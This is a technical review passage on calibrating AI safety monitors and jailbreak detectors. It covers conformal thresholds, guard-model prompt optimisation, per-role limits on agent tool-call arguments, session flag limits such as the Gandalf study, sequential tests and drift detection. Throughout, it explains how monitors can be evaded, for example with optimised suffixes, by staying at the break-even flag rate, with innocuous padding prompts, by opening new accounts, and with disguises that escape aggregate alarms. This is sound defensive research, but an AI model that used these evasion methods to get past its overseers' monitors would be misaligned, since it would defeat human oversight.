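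The average may also hide a group of prompts with a much higher error rate. Suppose a tenth of harmless prompts concern computer security, and the monitor flags 32% of these and 2% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is 5%, which is within the limit, but security professionals would find the service nearly unusable. In general, a limit of α permits a rate of up to α/π in a group that makes up a share π of the prompts.

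*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) measures how large this gap can become in a system that grants or denies access requests. With a 5% limit on wrongly granted requests, the system granted 4.6% of requests that its rules forbid outright. When the researchers replaced the learned model with an adversarial one that always favoured access, the system granted 39.1% of them. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) notes that no conformal method can in general guarantee the rate for each exact input.

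When a system can defer decisions, a limit on its errors across all cases does not limit its error rate on the cases it decides itself. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026), which concerns sorting security alerts, limits the share of all attack alerts that the system labels wrongly without deferring. If the system decides 20% of attacks itself and defers the rest, a 1% limit on all attacks allows it to be wrong on 5% of those it decides.

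### Harmless data and attack data

The rank argument compares a new prompt only with calibration prompts of the same kind, so limiting false positives requires harmless calibration prompts but no examples of attacks. Harmless prompts are plentiful, and ordinary users do not choose their words to manipulate the monitor's scores. A log containing a few unnoticed attacks is usually adequate. If 10 of 9,999 logged prompts are attacks with very high scores, a 1% threshold leaves 99 logged prompts above it, of which 89 are harmless, so the real false positive rate is about 0.9%. However, an attacker who could fill the log with high-scoring prompts could deliberately raise the threshold.

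Guaranteeing a limit on misses requires calibrating the monitor on attacks that resemble those it will face later. If a monitor is calibrated to miss 1% of last year's jailbreaks, the guarantee does not extend to new kinds. A limit on false positives does not limit misses. For example, a monitor that assigned scores at random would satisfy a 5% limit on false positives but catch only 5% of attacks.

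A threshold set on harmless prompts can produce too many false positives if those prompts differ from what users send. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals, and a perplexity filter, on four protected models. They set each threshold for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied it to prompts from real users. For MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal representations with stored harmless and malicious examples, the false positive rate on one set of real prompts ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%. On a second set, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. The small number of calibration prompts cannot explain the excess, because MTK had lower false positive rates when calibrated on equally few real prompts.

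Tehabsim and colleagues then recalibrated on real users' prompts. MTK's false positive rate fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average detection rate over 12 kinds of jailbreak also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. Much of the earlier detection had come from a threshold that was too low for real traffic. With a false positive limit of 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

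The averages hid some near-total failures. On Llama 3, MTK caught only 0.2% of attacks from SAA, a method that adds an optimised suffix to a request, although its AUROC for these attacks was 0.918. On Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. That difference of 2.2 percentage points in the false positive rate is within the ordinary variation between small calibration sets, so the choice of calibration prompts could determine whether MTK stops all SAA attacks or very few. The tests used only published attacks, and no attacker adapted to the detectors.

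### Calibrating on paraphrases

Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* bases the guarantee on a different kind of exchangeability. If a harmless prompt and its harmless paraphrases are interchangeable, the original should not tend to score higher than the paraphrases. In a set of one prompt and 19 paraphrases, each has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. Punjabi used such ranks to audit five production guard models on 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of questions that only sound dangerous. At their default thresholds, the guard models rejected between 5% and 92% of harmless paraphrases.

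Paraphrase-conformal calibration replaces the default threshold with a separate one for each prompt. It reduced the false positive rate on harmless content to 11–23%, but it also reduced detection on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests. Detection rates across the five models ranged from 36% to 100% before calibration. Afterwards, Llama Guard 4 detected 42% of the requests and the other four models detected 10–14%.

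Four of the five guard models therefore flagged attacks about as often as harmless prompts, which is no better than chance. The harmless prompts were unusually hard to classify, so this was a harder test than ordinary traffic would be. Still, the results suggest that these models had achieved high detection rates partly by flagging any prompt that sounded dangerous. Punjabi also proposes using the method as a diagnostic to distinguish guard models that classify requests by their meaning from those that rely on wording.

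### Guard models without scores

Some guard models return only a verdict, such as "block" or "allow", so there is no threshold to adjust. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) instead vary the instructions given to a general-purpose language model acting as the guard. They look for instructions that let through as much harmless text as possible while keeping the miss rate below a limit.

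Their first method, CPS, generates 20 sets of instructions from training data and tests them on held-out attacks. For each set, it calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest miss rate compatible with the observed number of misses at a chosen level of confidence. If a guard misses none of *m* attacks, the bound is 1 − β^(1/*m*), where β is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The method then chooses the set that allows the largest amount of harmless text among those whose bound is below the limit.

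The best of 20 candidates may have done well partly by luck, so CPS divides the accepted chance of error among them. If the overall chance is 10%, β is 0.5% for each candidate. Each candidate then needs 51 attacks with no observed misses to certify a miss rate below 10%, compared with 22 for a single candidate tested alone. The resulting guarantee is stronger than one that holds only on average over calibration sets, because the chosen instructions have a true miss rate below the limit with at least 90% probability.

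CPS fails if none of its 20 candidates is good enough, so a second method, CRISP, writes new instructions based on earlier results. Repeated tests on the same held-out attacks could overfit the instructions to those attacks, so CRISP limits the information the search receives from them. It first calculates a bound from the training data, then checks it against the held-out attacks. If the training bound is more conservative than the held-out result, the search receives only a pass. Otherwise it receives a rounded estimate, and each failure uses up part of a fixed allowance.

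Jawad and colleagues tested both methods on prompt injection, with two guard models, two datasets and limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. CRISP found instructions it could certify in all 12 settings and CPS in eight. Every certified guard stayed within its limit on new test data. On BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in ordinary documents, CRISP with GPT-4o-mini missed 2% of attacks at the 10% limit but allowed only 58% of harmless inputs. At the 30% limit it missed 20% and allowed 86%.

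The test attacks came from the same datasets as the calibration attacks, and Jawad and colleagues state that a change in the attacks, the users or the guard's underlying model can invalidate the certificate. They also tested one attack that the certificate does not cover, in which the attacker makes up to 100 attempts per request and succeeds if the guard allows any of them. The CRISP guard with the 10% limit let through at most 7% of requests. Two guards whose instructions came from ordinary optimisation let through 80%, and one of them reached that rate after only 40 attempts. This is encouraging, but the guard that let through the fewest attacks also blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

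### Separate limits within a tool call

An injected instruction does more damage in some arguments of an agent's tool call than in others. An email may reasonably influence the wording of a reply, but it should not determine which account receives a payment. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, therefore set a separate limit for each argument role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content. Their monitor scores how much each argument resembles untrusted text compared with the user's request, and blocks or replaces the argument if the score exceeds the limit for its role.

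A single limit across all arguments would protect rare roles poorly. About 12% of the arguments in Rahman and colleagues' tests were targets, so a 1% overall limit would allow attackers to corrupt roughly 8% of targets. Separate limits avoid this but need enough data for each role. With 145 to 531 calibration targets per model, the lowest limit the method could certify was between 0.2% and 0.7%. There were at most 22 calibration credentials, far too few for a 1% limit. They pooled credentials with targets and commands, so their certificate covers the pool and not credentials alone.

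The limit applies to the share of all arguments in a role that an attacker has corrupted and the monitor has allowed. In the benchmarks, between 85% and 94% of targets were attacked. If only one in 1,000 were attacked, a monitor that allowed every attack would still satisfy a 1% limit. An operator with ordinary traffic should therefore calibrate on attacked arguments alone, an option that Rahman and colleagues describe.

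The researchers tested the method on recorded runs of agents based on six language models. To test the method under distribution shift, they kept the thresholds fixed and changed the attacks or the model in eight ways, with a 2% limit on corrupted targets. The table gives the share of these tests in which each method stayed within the limit, averaged over 20 random splits of the data.

| Method | Thresholds kept from the original data | Thresholds recalibrated after the shift |
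|---|---|---|
| One conformal threshold for all roles | 57.5% | Not reported |
| One threshold per role, without the conformal correction | 100% | 89.4% |
| One conformal threshold per role | 100% | 97.5% |

Separating the roles made the fixed thresholds robust, since the method did just as well without the conformal correction, which helped only after recalibration. The role thresholds were also strict, which left a margin for distribution shift. They interfered with 30.6% of harmless arguments, compared with 6.6% for a simpler rule modelled on an earlier defence.

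That caution made the agents less useful. They completed 35.1% of tasks without a defence, 9.9% when the monitor rejected every call with a flagged argument, and 25.2% when it restored trusted values instead. These are estimates from recordings, in which the agent could not try something else after a block.

A harder test removed the attacker's exact words from the text that the monitor could compare. The AUROC of a score based on overlapping words fell from 0.76 to 0.39, worse than guessing. With its old threshold, the simpler rule let attackers corrupt 4.8% of targets on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the role thresholds preserved the guarantee and kept the average at 0.04%, but only by making the monitor block almost everything, which interfered with 84% of harmless arguments.

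### When the attacker chooses the prompt

The main objection to guarantees of this kind is that attackers deliberately break exchangeability. An attacker can write a prompt designed to score low after the operator has fixed the threshold, so its score is not equally likely to take each rank among the calibration attacks, as exchangeability requires. Leong's optimised suffixes, for example, brought nearly half of the harmful prompts below the threshold. A limit on misses calibrated on the original prompts would not have held for the altered ones.

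The objection applies to the limit on misses, which fails under attack and matters more for safety. The limit on false positives still holds as long as the attacker cannot influence the calibration data, because the attacker does not write other people's harmless prompts.

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured a failure of this kind in question answering rather than harm detection. Their system answers multiple-choice questions by keeping every option whose probability, according to a language model, meets a cut-off. Conformal calibration sets the cut-off so that the kept options include the correct answer 90% of the time. Hu and Su calibrated four open models answering alone, then showed them an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer.

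Coverage, the share of questions for which the correct answer stayed above the cut-off, fell from 90% to 73.9%. The questions were the same, but the models now assigned lower probabilities to the correct answers. With a cut-off of 0.3, for instance, a correct answer is kept if its probability is 0.5 but excluded if it falls to 0.1. A disguised request can get past a monitor in a similar way, because the disguise changes its score but not its harmful aim.

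An attacker can also target the questions on which a system reports the least confidence, which does not require knowing the correct answers. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and attacked only the 10% of questions with the lowest reported confidence. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, so an operator who monitored the average might have noticed little.

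Deferral gave partial protection. Under one published rule, the system acts alone if only one option remains and otherwise asks a person. The combined system acted on the wrong answer for 12.1% of the questions where the invented conversation changed its first choice from right to wrong. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, the rate was 71.4%.

These results depend on the settings. Coverage barely fell when the target was 99%, because the cut-off then excluded almost nothing. A second way of choosing the options also seemed to resist the attack, but it kept nearly all four options for every question. The numbers do not apply to safety monitors, which try to detect harm rather than find correct answers. However, a monitor's operator also calibrates first, and an attacker can then change how the model scores the same content.

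### Recalibration, grouping and worst-case bounds

Recalibrating on the new attack restores exchangeability for as long as the attacker keeps using it. When Hu and Su calibrated on answers given under pressure, coverage returned to 90.0%, but the average number of remaining options rose from 2.4 to 3.1 out of four, and the system acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% originally. A 1% limit on misses also requires at least 99 labelled examples of the new attack, and the operator has to notice the attack before collecting them. Persist-3, from *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), uses conformal p-values to look for such changes, and adaptive conformal inference adjusts the limit as errors are found.

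Weighted conformal methods try to avoid collecting new labels by giving more weight to calibration cases that are more common in current traffic. They did not help Hu and Su, because the questions were equally common before and after the attack. Counting the invented conversation as part of the input does not help either, since the attacker can change the conversation once the defender has estimated the weights.

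Stratification calibrates a separate threshold for each group, as Rahman and colleagues did for roles. It works when the monitor can tell which group a new case belongs to. Hu and Su tried one threshold per language model, but coverage still fell to between 61% and 74% on three of the four models because the attack changed the scores within each group. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends the idea from separate groups to a set of possible shifts, but the defender still has to choose that set in advance.

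The monitor usually cannot identify the kind of attack, so the operator can calibrate a threshold for each known kind and use the lowest. If three kinds need thresholds of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, a threshold of 0.2 limits the expected misses for each, and this limit holds even if the mix of these attacks changes. But the most evasive kind then determines how many harmless prompts the monitor flags, and attacks of a fourth kind may score 0.1 and go undetected.

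Changing the monitor to catch one kind of attack can also make it miss more of the others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's stored malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 kinds fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell, and detection of the other kinds fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

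Worst-case bounds are meant to cover attacks that nobody has seen. To limit the damage from a shift of known size, Rahman and colleagues use a bound of the kind developed in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). If a threshold keeps the expected loss below α on the old data, the expected loss on new data is at most α plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. In one of their tests, the loss at a fixed threshold reached its 2% limit when this distance was about 0.41. The bound at that distance is 43%, which is far too loose to be useful. An attacker who switches to entirely new prompts can make the distance 1, and the bound then no longer rules out every attack getting through.

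Another approach sets the threshold from worst-case scores. For each calibration attack, the operator finds the lowest score that any permitted change, such as a rewording within ten edits, could produce. If an attack scores 0.9 as written but some permitted change lowers it to 0.4, it enters the ranking at 0.4. The limit then holds against an attacker who makes only permitted changes to attacks like those in the calibration set. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the operator needs the true worst case for every calibration point, which is a hard certification problem. Searching for bad cases is not enough, because a better search might find a lower score. Text allows so many rewordings, translations and disguises that any set of changes small enough to certify is likely to leave out some that a real attacker would try.

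## Limits that tighten during a user's session

A calibrated threshold limits the error rate on a single prompt, but an attacker can send many. Some dynamic defences therefore factor in the user's earlier prompts, and become stricter or end the session after repeated flags.

### Repeated attempts

If a monitor catches 95% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 64% chance of getting at least one of twenty past it. The monitor will usually have flagged most of those attempts, but if it judges each prompt alone, earlier flags don't affect how it treats later prompts. If the service instead ends the session at the third flag, the attacker has to succeed within three attempts, which has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³).

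The limit rarely affects harmless users if false alarms are rare and independent of one another. With a false positive rate of 1% per prompt, a harmless session of twenty prompts has an 18% chance of at least one flag, but only about a 0.1% chance of three or more.

Real attempts are not independent, and the chance of success may level off. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), which proposes a way of scoring whole conversations, cites a study that found multi-turn jailbreaks roughly equivalent to repeated single attempts. In that study, the chance of success after *k* attempts followed the curve

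*S*(*k*) = *A* − *Be*^(−*ck*),

which rises towards a ceiling, *A*. The example above corresponds to *A* = *B* = 1 and *c* = 0.05. If half of all attackers had only ideas that never work, *A* and *B* would be 0.5. Twenty attempts would then succeed 32% of the time without a limit, and 7% with a limit of three flags. The limit would still prevent more than three quarters of the successes.

### Users whose harmless prompts are often borderline

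The figure of one harmless session in a thousand is calculated as if every user had the same false-alarm rate, but the rate depends on what people write about. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector could plausibly flag 30% of a security professional's prompts throughout the day. The table shows the effects of different limits over twenty prompts.

| Flags that end the session | Attacker's chance of success | Chance of ending a harmless session at a 1% false positive rate | Chance of ending a harmless session at a 30% false positive rate |
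|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.7% | 99% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.1% | 96% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.0001% | 76% |
| 10 | 40% | Almost zero | 5% |
| No limit | 64% | Zero | Zero |

To keep the security professional's risk down to 5%, the service would have to allow ten flags, which gives the attacker a 40% chance.

The average false positive rate can hide this problem. Suppose the monitor flags 0.4% of prompts from 98% of harmless users and 30% of prompts from the other 2%. The average is about 1%, but a limit of three flags ends 1.9% of harmless sessions, compared with 0.1% if every user were flagged at the average rate. Nearly all of the ended sessions belong to the smaller group.

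A service can instead count only consecutive flags. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) describes a tutoring system that imposes a temporary cooldown or a rate limit after several blocked prompts in a row. If three consecutive flags triggered the restriction, the security professional would face it in 31% of twenty-prompt sessions, compared with 96% when all flags count. But an attacker could avoid it by asking a harmless question after every second blocked prompt. The paper does not measure how often the rule stops attackers or interrupts students, because its test prompts came from static datasets with no record of timing or repeated attempts.

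### The Gandalf experiment

The largest public test of session limits comes from Lakera, a company that sells security for language models. The threat model in *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) treats attackers and ordinary users as separate populations. Both send prompts in sessions and see the replies, so an attacker can use each reply to improve the next attempt. The developer tries to stop attackers without hindering ordinary users.

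Two measures express these aims. The attacker failure rate is the share of attackers' sessions that end without a successful attack. The session completion rate is the share of harmless sessions that the defence does not block. A developer who gives usability a weight λ between 0 and 1 then maximises

*V* = (1 − λ) × attacker failure rate + λ × session completion rate.

In the table's example, with λ = 0.4 and a false positive rate of 1%, the best limit is two flags. With that limit, the attacker fails 90% of the time and harmless users complete 98% of their sessions, so *V* is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.93. With a false positive rate of 30%, the best limit is ten flags.

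The attack data come from an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. The researchers randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks: open-ended chat, summarising text, or conversation about a single topic. The early levels had little or no defence. Three middle levels, in random order, each used one defence: a search for forbidden words, a second model call to detect attacks, or a long system prompt. The last level combined all three. In October and early November 2024, players sent 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions.

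Many players won by trying repeatedly. In open-ended chat with GPT-4, successful players needed an average of 1.4 prompts with no defence and 86.6 against the combined defences. The attacker failure rate rose from 11% to 78%. Only players who had beaten the middle levels reached the last one, so a typical attacker would probably have failed there more often.

Pfister and colleagues tested session limits on sessions in which the player had found the password with a final prompt that none of the three defences blocked. They ran all the earlier prompts from these sessions through the defences and counted the flags. With the combined defences, a limit of three flags would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

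The researchers applied the limit to recorded sessions, so no player knew about it. A player who expected a lockout after three flags might have tried fewer obvious attacks, or practised elsewhere first. The sessions also came from the middle levels, where players faced one main defence at a time, but the count included flags from all three defences. A player who had seen the other two block a prompt might have changed approach sooner. Attempts to extract a password may also differ from other attacks, and Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that the game's narrow subject limits how far the results generalise.

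The evidence on harmless users is weaker still, because everyone in the game was an attacker. To measure false flags, the researchers used 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and 60 borderline ones they wrote themselves, such as questions about ciphers or how to protect a password. Depending on the model, the combined defences wrongly flagged 1.9% to 11.0% of the ordinary prompts and 26.3% to 42.0% of the borderline ones. At those rates, a three-flag limit would end 0.6% to 38% of sessions with twenty ordinary prompts and at least 93% of sessions with twenty borderline ones.

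Pfister and colleagues had no real harmless sessions, so they calculated completion rates with a binomial formula. The formula assumes that false alarms are independent and that harmless sessions are as long as attackers' sessions. Real users tend to return to the same subjects, which concentrates false alarms on a few people, as in the example of the 2% of users. The completion rate also doesn't count blocked prompts in sessions that stay under the limit. At a 30% false positive rate and a limit of ten, 95% of twenty-prompt sessions count as complete, although the average user has six prompts blocked.

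### Weighing flags against unflagged prompts

A simple limit treats three flags in four prompts the same as three flags in four hundred. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, also counts unflagged prompts as evidence that a user is harmless. It compares two hypotheses. In a session, these could be that the user is harmless and the monitor flags each prompt with probability *r*₀, or that the user is an attacker and the probability is *r*₁. Each prompt changes the accumulated evidence by the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two hypotheses:

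- a flag adds ln(*r*₁/*r*₀)
- an unflagged prompt adds ln((1 − *r*₁)/(1 − *r*₀)), which is negative.

The test stops when the total reaches an upper boundary of approximately ln((1 − β)/α) or a lower boundary of approximately ln(β/(1 − α)), where α is the acceptable chance of ending a harmless session and β is the acceptable chance of clearing an attacker.

Suppose the monitor flags 5% of a harmless user's prompts and 50% of an attacker's, since attackers also send ordinary messages. Each flag then adds 2.30 to the total, and each unflagged prompt subtracts 0.64. With α = 0.1% and β = 10%, the boundaries are 6.80 and −2.30. Three flags in a row would bring the total to 6.91 and end the session. In the following session, two unflagged prompts delay that decision.

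| Prompt | Flagged? | Accumulated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2.30 |
| 2 | Yes | 4.61 |
| 3 | No | 3.96 |
| 4 | No | 3.32 |
| 5 | Yes | 5.62 |
| 6 | Yes | 7.93 |

The third flag leaves the total below 6.80, so the session continues until the fourth. When both flag rates are low, the test behaves much like a simple limit. At rates of 0.1% and 1%, for instance, a flag still adds 2.30 but an unflagged prompt subtracts only 0.009.

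The lower boundary is a problem for a security monitor. In the example, four unflagged prompts in a row bring the total to −2.57, and the test would classify the user as harmless and stop. An attacker could therefore send four innocuous prompts first. The usual remedy is a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative and keeps monitoring. However, the error rates α and β no longer apply, because a harmless user who stays long enough will eventually trigger an alarm by chance.

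Both versions have a break-even flag rate at which the evidence neither grows nor shrinks on average. In this example it is 0.64/(2.30 + 0.64), or 22%. An attacker who sends four innocuous prompts with every attempt stays just below this rate and can continue for a long time. For the security professional, with 30% of prompts flagged, the evidence grows by 0.24 per prompt on average and would reach the upper boundary after about 28 prompts. This happens because the test compares only two hypotheses, and the professional's record fits the attacker hypothesis better.

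### Adding up scores within a conversation

An attacker may also spread one request over several turns, none of which scores high enough for a flag. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, add up risk scores instead of counting flags. Their monitor turns the score for each turn into log odds, Λ, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, κ, and accumulates the result with a floor at zero:

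*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ).

If κ is −3, three turns that score 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4 bring the total to 4.26, although none would exceed a threshold of 0.5 on its own. A harmless turn that scores 0.01 then lowers the total to 2.67. Because of the floor, even a long run of harmless turns at the start cannot offset later attacks.

The monitor raises an alarm when *G* reaches a limit. If *G* is high but below the limit, a small model simulates how the conversation might continue with an attacker and with a harmless user. A large enough difference between the two simulated conversations also triggers an alarm.

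On XGuard-Train, a collection of multi-turn attacks, SafeDream raised its alarm an average of 1.11 turns before the protected model complied. Five monitors that judged each turn separately raised theirs an average of 0.07 to 0.59 turns too late. SafeDream also raised false alarms in 7.9% of harmless conversations, compared with 14.7% to 22.4% for those monitors. Yan and colleagues trained it on other conversations from the same collection, which may explain part of its advantage. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so they could not adapt to the running total. SafeDream's false alarm rate may be acceptable for triggering a closer check, but it is far too high for locking users out.

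Results on assembled conversations can also be misleading when attacks and harmless conversations differ in length. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, found that simple classifiers separated the two almost perfectly, largely by using the number of turns. A monitor that learned this shortcut would flag people who talk for a long time.

Context can also prevent false alarms. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector on recorded conversations and counted a conversation as flagged if any turn was. Giving the detector the user's earlier messages, rather than each turn alone, reduced the share of harmless conversations it flagged from 51% to 22% and the share of harmful conversations it missed from 6.3% to 4.2%.

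### An attacker who knows the test

An attacker who knows the rule can aim for the break-even rate. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) calculates how much this attacker can gain by interfering with an AI system that has already passed a safety assessment. In this setting, a monitor records whether each task ends in an unwanted event, such as a security violation, and permanently stops the system when there is enough evidence of interference.

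In one setting, the monitor tests whether events occur in at most 22.5% of tasks, the assumed limit without interference, against a single alternative of 88%. An event adds 1.36 to the evidence and a task without one subtracts 1.87, so the evidence rises on average only if events occur in more than about 58% of tasks. An attacker who stays just below that rate causes about 35 more events per 100 tasks than the 22.5% limit allows, and may never trigger an alarm. Singh worked backwards from the last task and found that the best possible adaptive attacker gains 35.22 extra events over 100 tasks.

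A mixture monitor closes most of this gap. It calculates a likelihood ratio for each of 100 alternative rates, evenly spaced between 22.5% and 100%, so one of them will be close to whatever steady rate the attacker chooses. The monitor raises an alarm when the average ratio reaches 20. By a standard inequality, this limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period to 1/20.

For example, suppose events occur in half of the tasks. After 100 tasks, the single-alternative monitor's evidence is 50 × 1.36 − 50 × 1.87, or about −25, which does not indicate an attack. For an alternative of 50%, the evidence is about 18. Averaging over 100 alternatives subtracts at most ln 100 (4.6), which leaves more than 13, far above the alarm level of ln 20 (3.0). The mixture monitor would have raised the alarm by about the 42nd task.

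The best adaptive attacker gains 13.73 extra events over 100 tasks against the mixture, compared with 35.22 against a single alternative. In a second setting, with a reference rate of 45%, the figures are 14.49 and 24.40. The difference grows with the number of tasks, because the gain against a single alternative can rise in proportion to that number, while the limit for the mixture rises roughly with its square root.

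Singh also ran a live test in which the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its running total. Over 24 planned tasks, the average number of violations fell from 12.00 without a monitor to 3.81 with the mixture and 4.71 with a single alternative. The mixture's advantage was much smaller than in the calculation. The mixture also halved the average number of tasks run, to 12.21, by stopping the system. The violation rate per completed task fell from 50% to 31%, so much of the reduction came from running fewer tasks. Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 runs without interference.

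The same mathematics offers less protection when applied to user sessions. Singh assumes a trustworthy record of every violation, but a session monitor has only its own flags. The bound would limit how many flags an attacker can collect, but not how many unflagged attacks succeed. The reference rate also has to be high enough to accommodate every harmless user. If the operator sets it at 30% to protect the security professional, an attacker can have 30 of every 100 prompts flagged without counting as unusual.

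### New accounts and locked-out users

A session limit depends on the service's ability to recognise a returning user. If three flags close an account, the attacker in the first example succeeds with 14% of accounts, so needs seven on average. Seven accounts allow 21 attempts and give a 66% chance of success, slightly higher than the chance from twenty attempts with no limit. Pfister and colleagues counted only each player's first session at a given level and task, so their 75% does not account for players starting again. Limits help more where accounts are slow or expensive to obtain. If an attacker spreads attempts over many accounts, it may take an alarm that monitors all traffic to reveal the pattern.

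The base-rate problem applies to lockouts too. Suppose attackers account for 1,000 of a million sessions, and each session has twenty prompts. A three-flag limit stops about 857 of the attackers. If false alarms affect 1% of harmless prompts and are spread evenly across users, the limit also ends about 1,000 harmless sessions, so 46% of lockouts are correct. If 2% of harmless users attract most of the false alarms, as in the earlier example, the limit ends about 19,300 harmless sessions, and only 4% of lockouts are correct.

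So many mistakes make permanent bans hard to justify, but milder responses also protect less. A one-hour cooldown after every third flag would stretch twenty attempts over at least six hours, but the attacker's chance of success would still be 64%. The service could instead lower the monitor's threshold after two flags and let the session continue. If the stricter setting caught 99% of attacks, the attacker's chance of success over twenty attempts would be 25%. If it also raised the false positive rate from 1% to 10%, most users would never notice, since only 1.7% of their twenty-prompt sessions reach two flags. The security professional would reach the stricter setting in almost every session and would then lose more than 30% of their prompts.

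## Detecting that the attacks have changed

Session limits act on one user at a time. An operator can also watch a monitor's scores across many users and raise an alarm when recent scores no longer look like past ones. The operator rarely has labels for which prompts are attacks, and this method doesn't need them.

### Why a monitor fails silently

A monitor scores each prompt, but the operator gets no indication of whether the score was right. Leong points out that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until true labels arrive, and that periodic checks may find the problem only after days or weeks. Reviewers who look only at flagged prompts will find false positives but no missed attacks.

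Checking unflagged prompts at random is slow because so few of them are attacks. In the earlier example of a million prompts, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate misses 50 of the 1,000 attacks, or about one in every 20,000 unflagged prompts. If a new way of disguising attacks raises the number of misses to 500, the total number of flags falls only from 10,940 to 10,490, which could be ordinary variation. A reviewer who then labels 1,000 random unflagged prompts has a 60% chance of finding no attacks.

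Software faults can also go unnoticed. Leong used three reasoning models as monitors and capped their output, including hidden reasoning, at 16 tokens. All three used all 16 tokens on reasoning and returned no score for any of 100 prompts. With a 500-token cap, they scored nearly all the prompts. If the surrounding software treats a missing score as "safe", every attack passes without an error message. A looser cap can affect mainly the attacks. At 80 tokens, OpenAI's o3 returned a score for only 13% of harmful prompts with optimised suffixes, while a curve fitted to the results implies a rate above 99% for simple harmless prompts. The harmful prompts were also longer, so the experiment does not show why they needed more tokens.

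### What a change in scores can reveal

The mix of prompts can change, so that attacks or some kinds of harmless prompt become more common. The wording can change, for example when users ask for the same things in another language. The monitor's false positive or false negative rate can also change. These changes can happen separately, and an alarm based on scores responds to only some of them.

| Example | Effect on scores | Effect on error rates at a threshold of 0.5 | Would an alarm respond? |
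|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar attacks rise from 0.1% to 30% of prompts | Many more high scores | None | Yes |
| Users paste in more code, and typical harmless scores rise from 0.05 to 0.2 | Most scores rise | None | Yes |
| Users switch to a language that the monitor scores in the same way | None | None | No |
| A new disguise makes attacks score 0.01 | A few high scores disappear | More missed attacks | Only if attacks were common |

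The last row matters most for safety. In the example of a million prompts, the disguise moves 450 scores, or 0.045% of the total, from above the threshold to below it. Even with a million scores, chance alone often produces differences of 0.1 percentage points, so an alarm on all traffic would miss this change. An operator would have to watch a narrower stream in which attacks are more common, such as the prompts that a first-stage monitor escalates, but a good disguise may keep attacks out of that stream too.

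### Comparing recent scores with old ones

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures how far apart two sets of scores are. For every possible score *x*, it finds the share of each set at or below *x*, and its statistic is the largest gap between those shares:

*D* = maxₓ |*F*_recent(*x*) − *F*_reference(*x*)|.

If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the gap at that point is 0.30, so *D* is at least 0.30. The test can detect a change in the spread of the scores as well as in their average.

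In the sliding-window version, the operator freezes a reference set from a normal period and recalculates *D* for the most recent *w* scores each time a prompt arrives. The usual tables of critical values do not apply, because a large *D* is more likely to arise by chance when the test is repeated over thousands of overlapping windows. Leong instead ran 50 streams in which nothing changed, recorded the largest *D* in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those maxima. The resulting false alarm rate applies only to streams about as long as those 50, and an operator who runs the test for long enough should expect a false alarm eventually.

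The window also limits how quickly the test can detect a change. If new prompts make up 20% of the window, they can raise *D* by only about 0.20, however strange their scores. One of Leong's experiments used a window of 100 and a threshold of 0.292, so it took about 30 new prompts with completely different scores to trigger the alarm. New prompts that stayed at 5% of traffic would hardly ever have triggered it.

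### Betting that something has changed

A betting test can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It combines Ville's 1939 inequality with conformal p-values, an approach that *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) traces to work by Vovk and colleagues in 2003. If nothing has changed, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by *f*(*p*) after each prompt, where *f* averages 1 over that range. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) interprets the capital as the evidence against "no change".

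The bets are fair, so while nothing changes the expected capital after the next prompt equals the current capital:

E(*S*ₙ₊₁ | *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ) = *S*ₙ.

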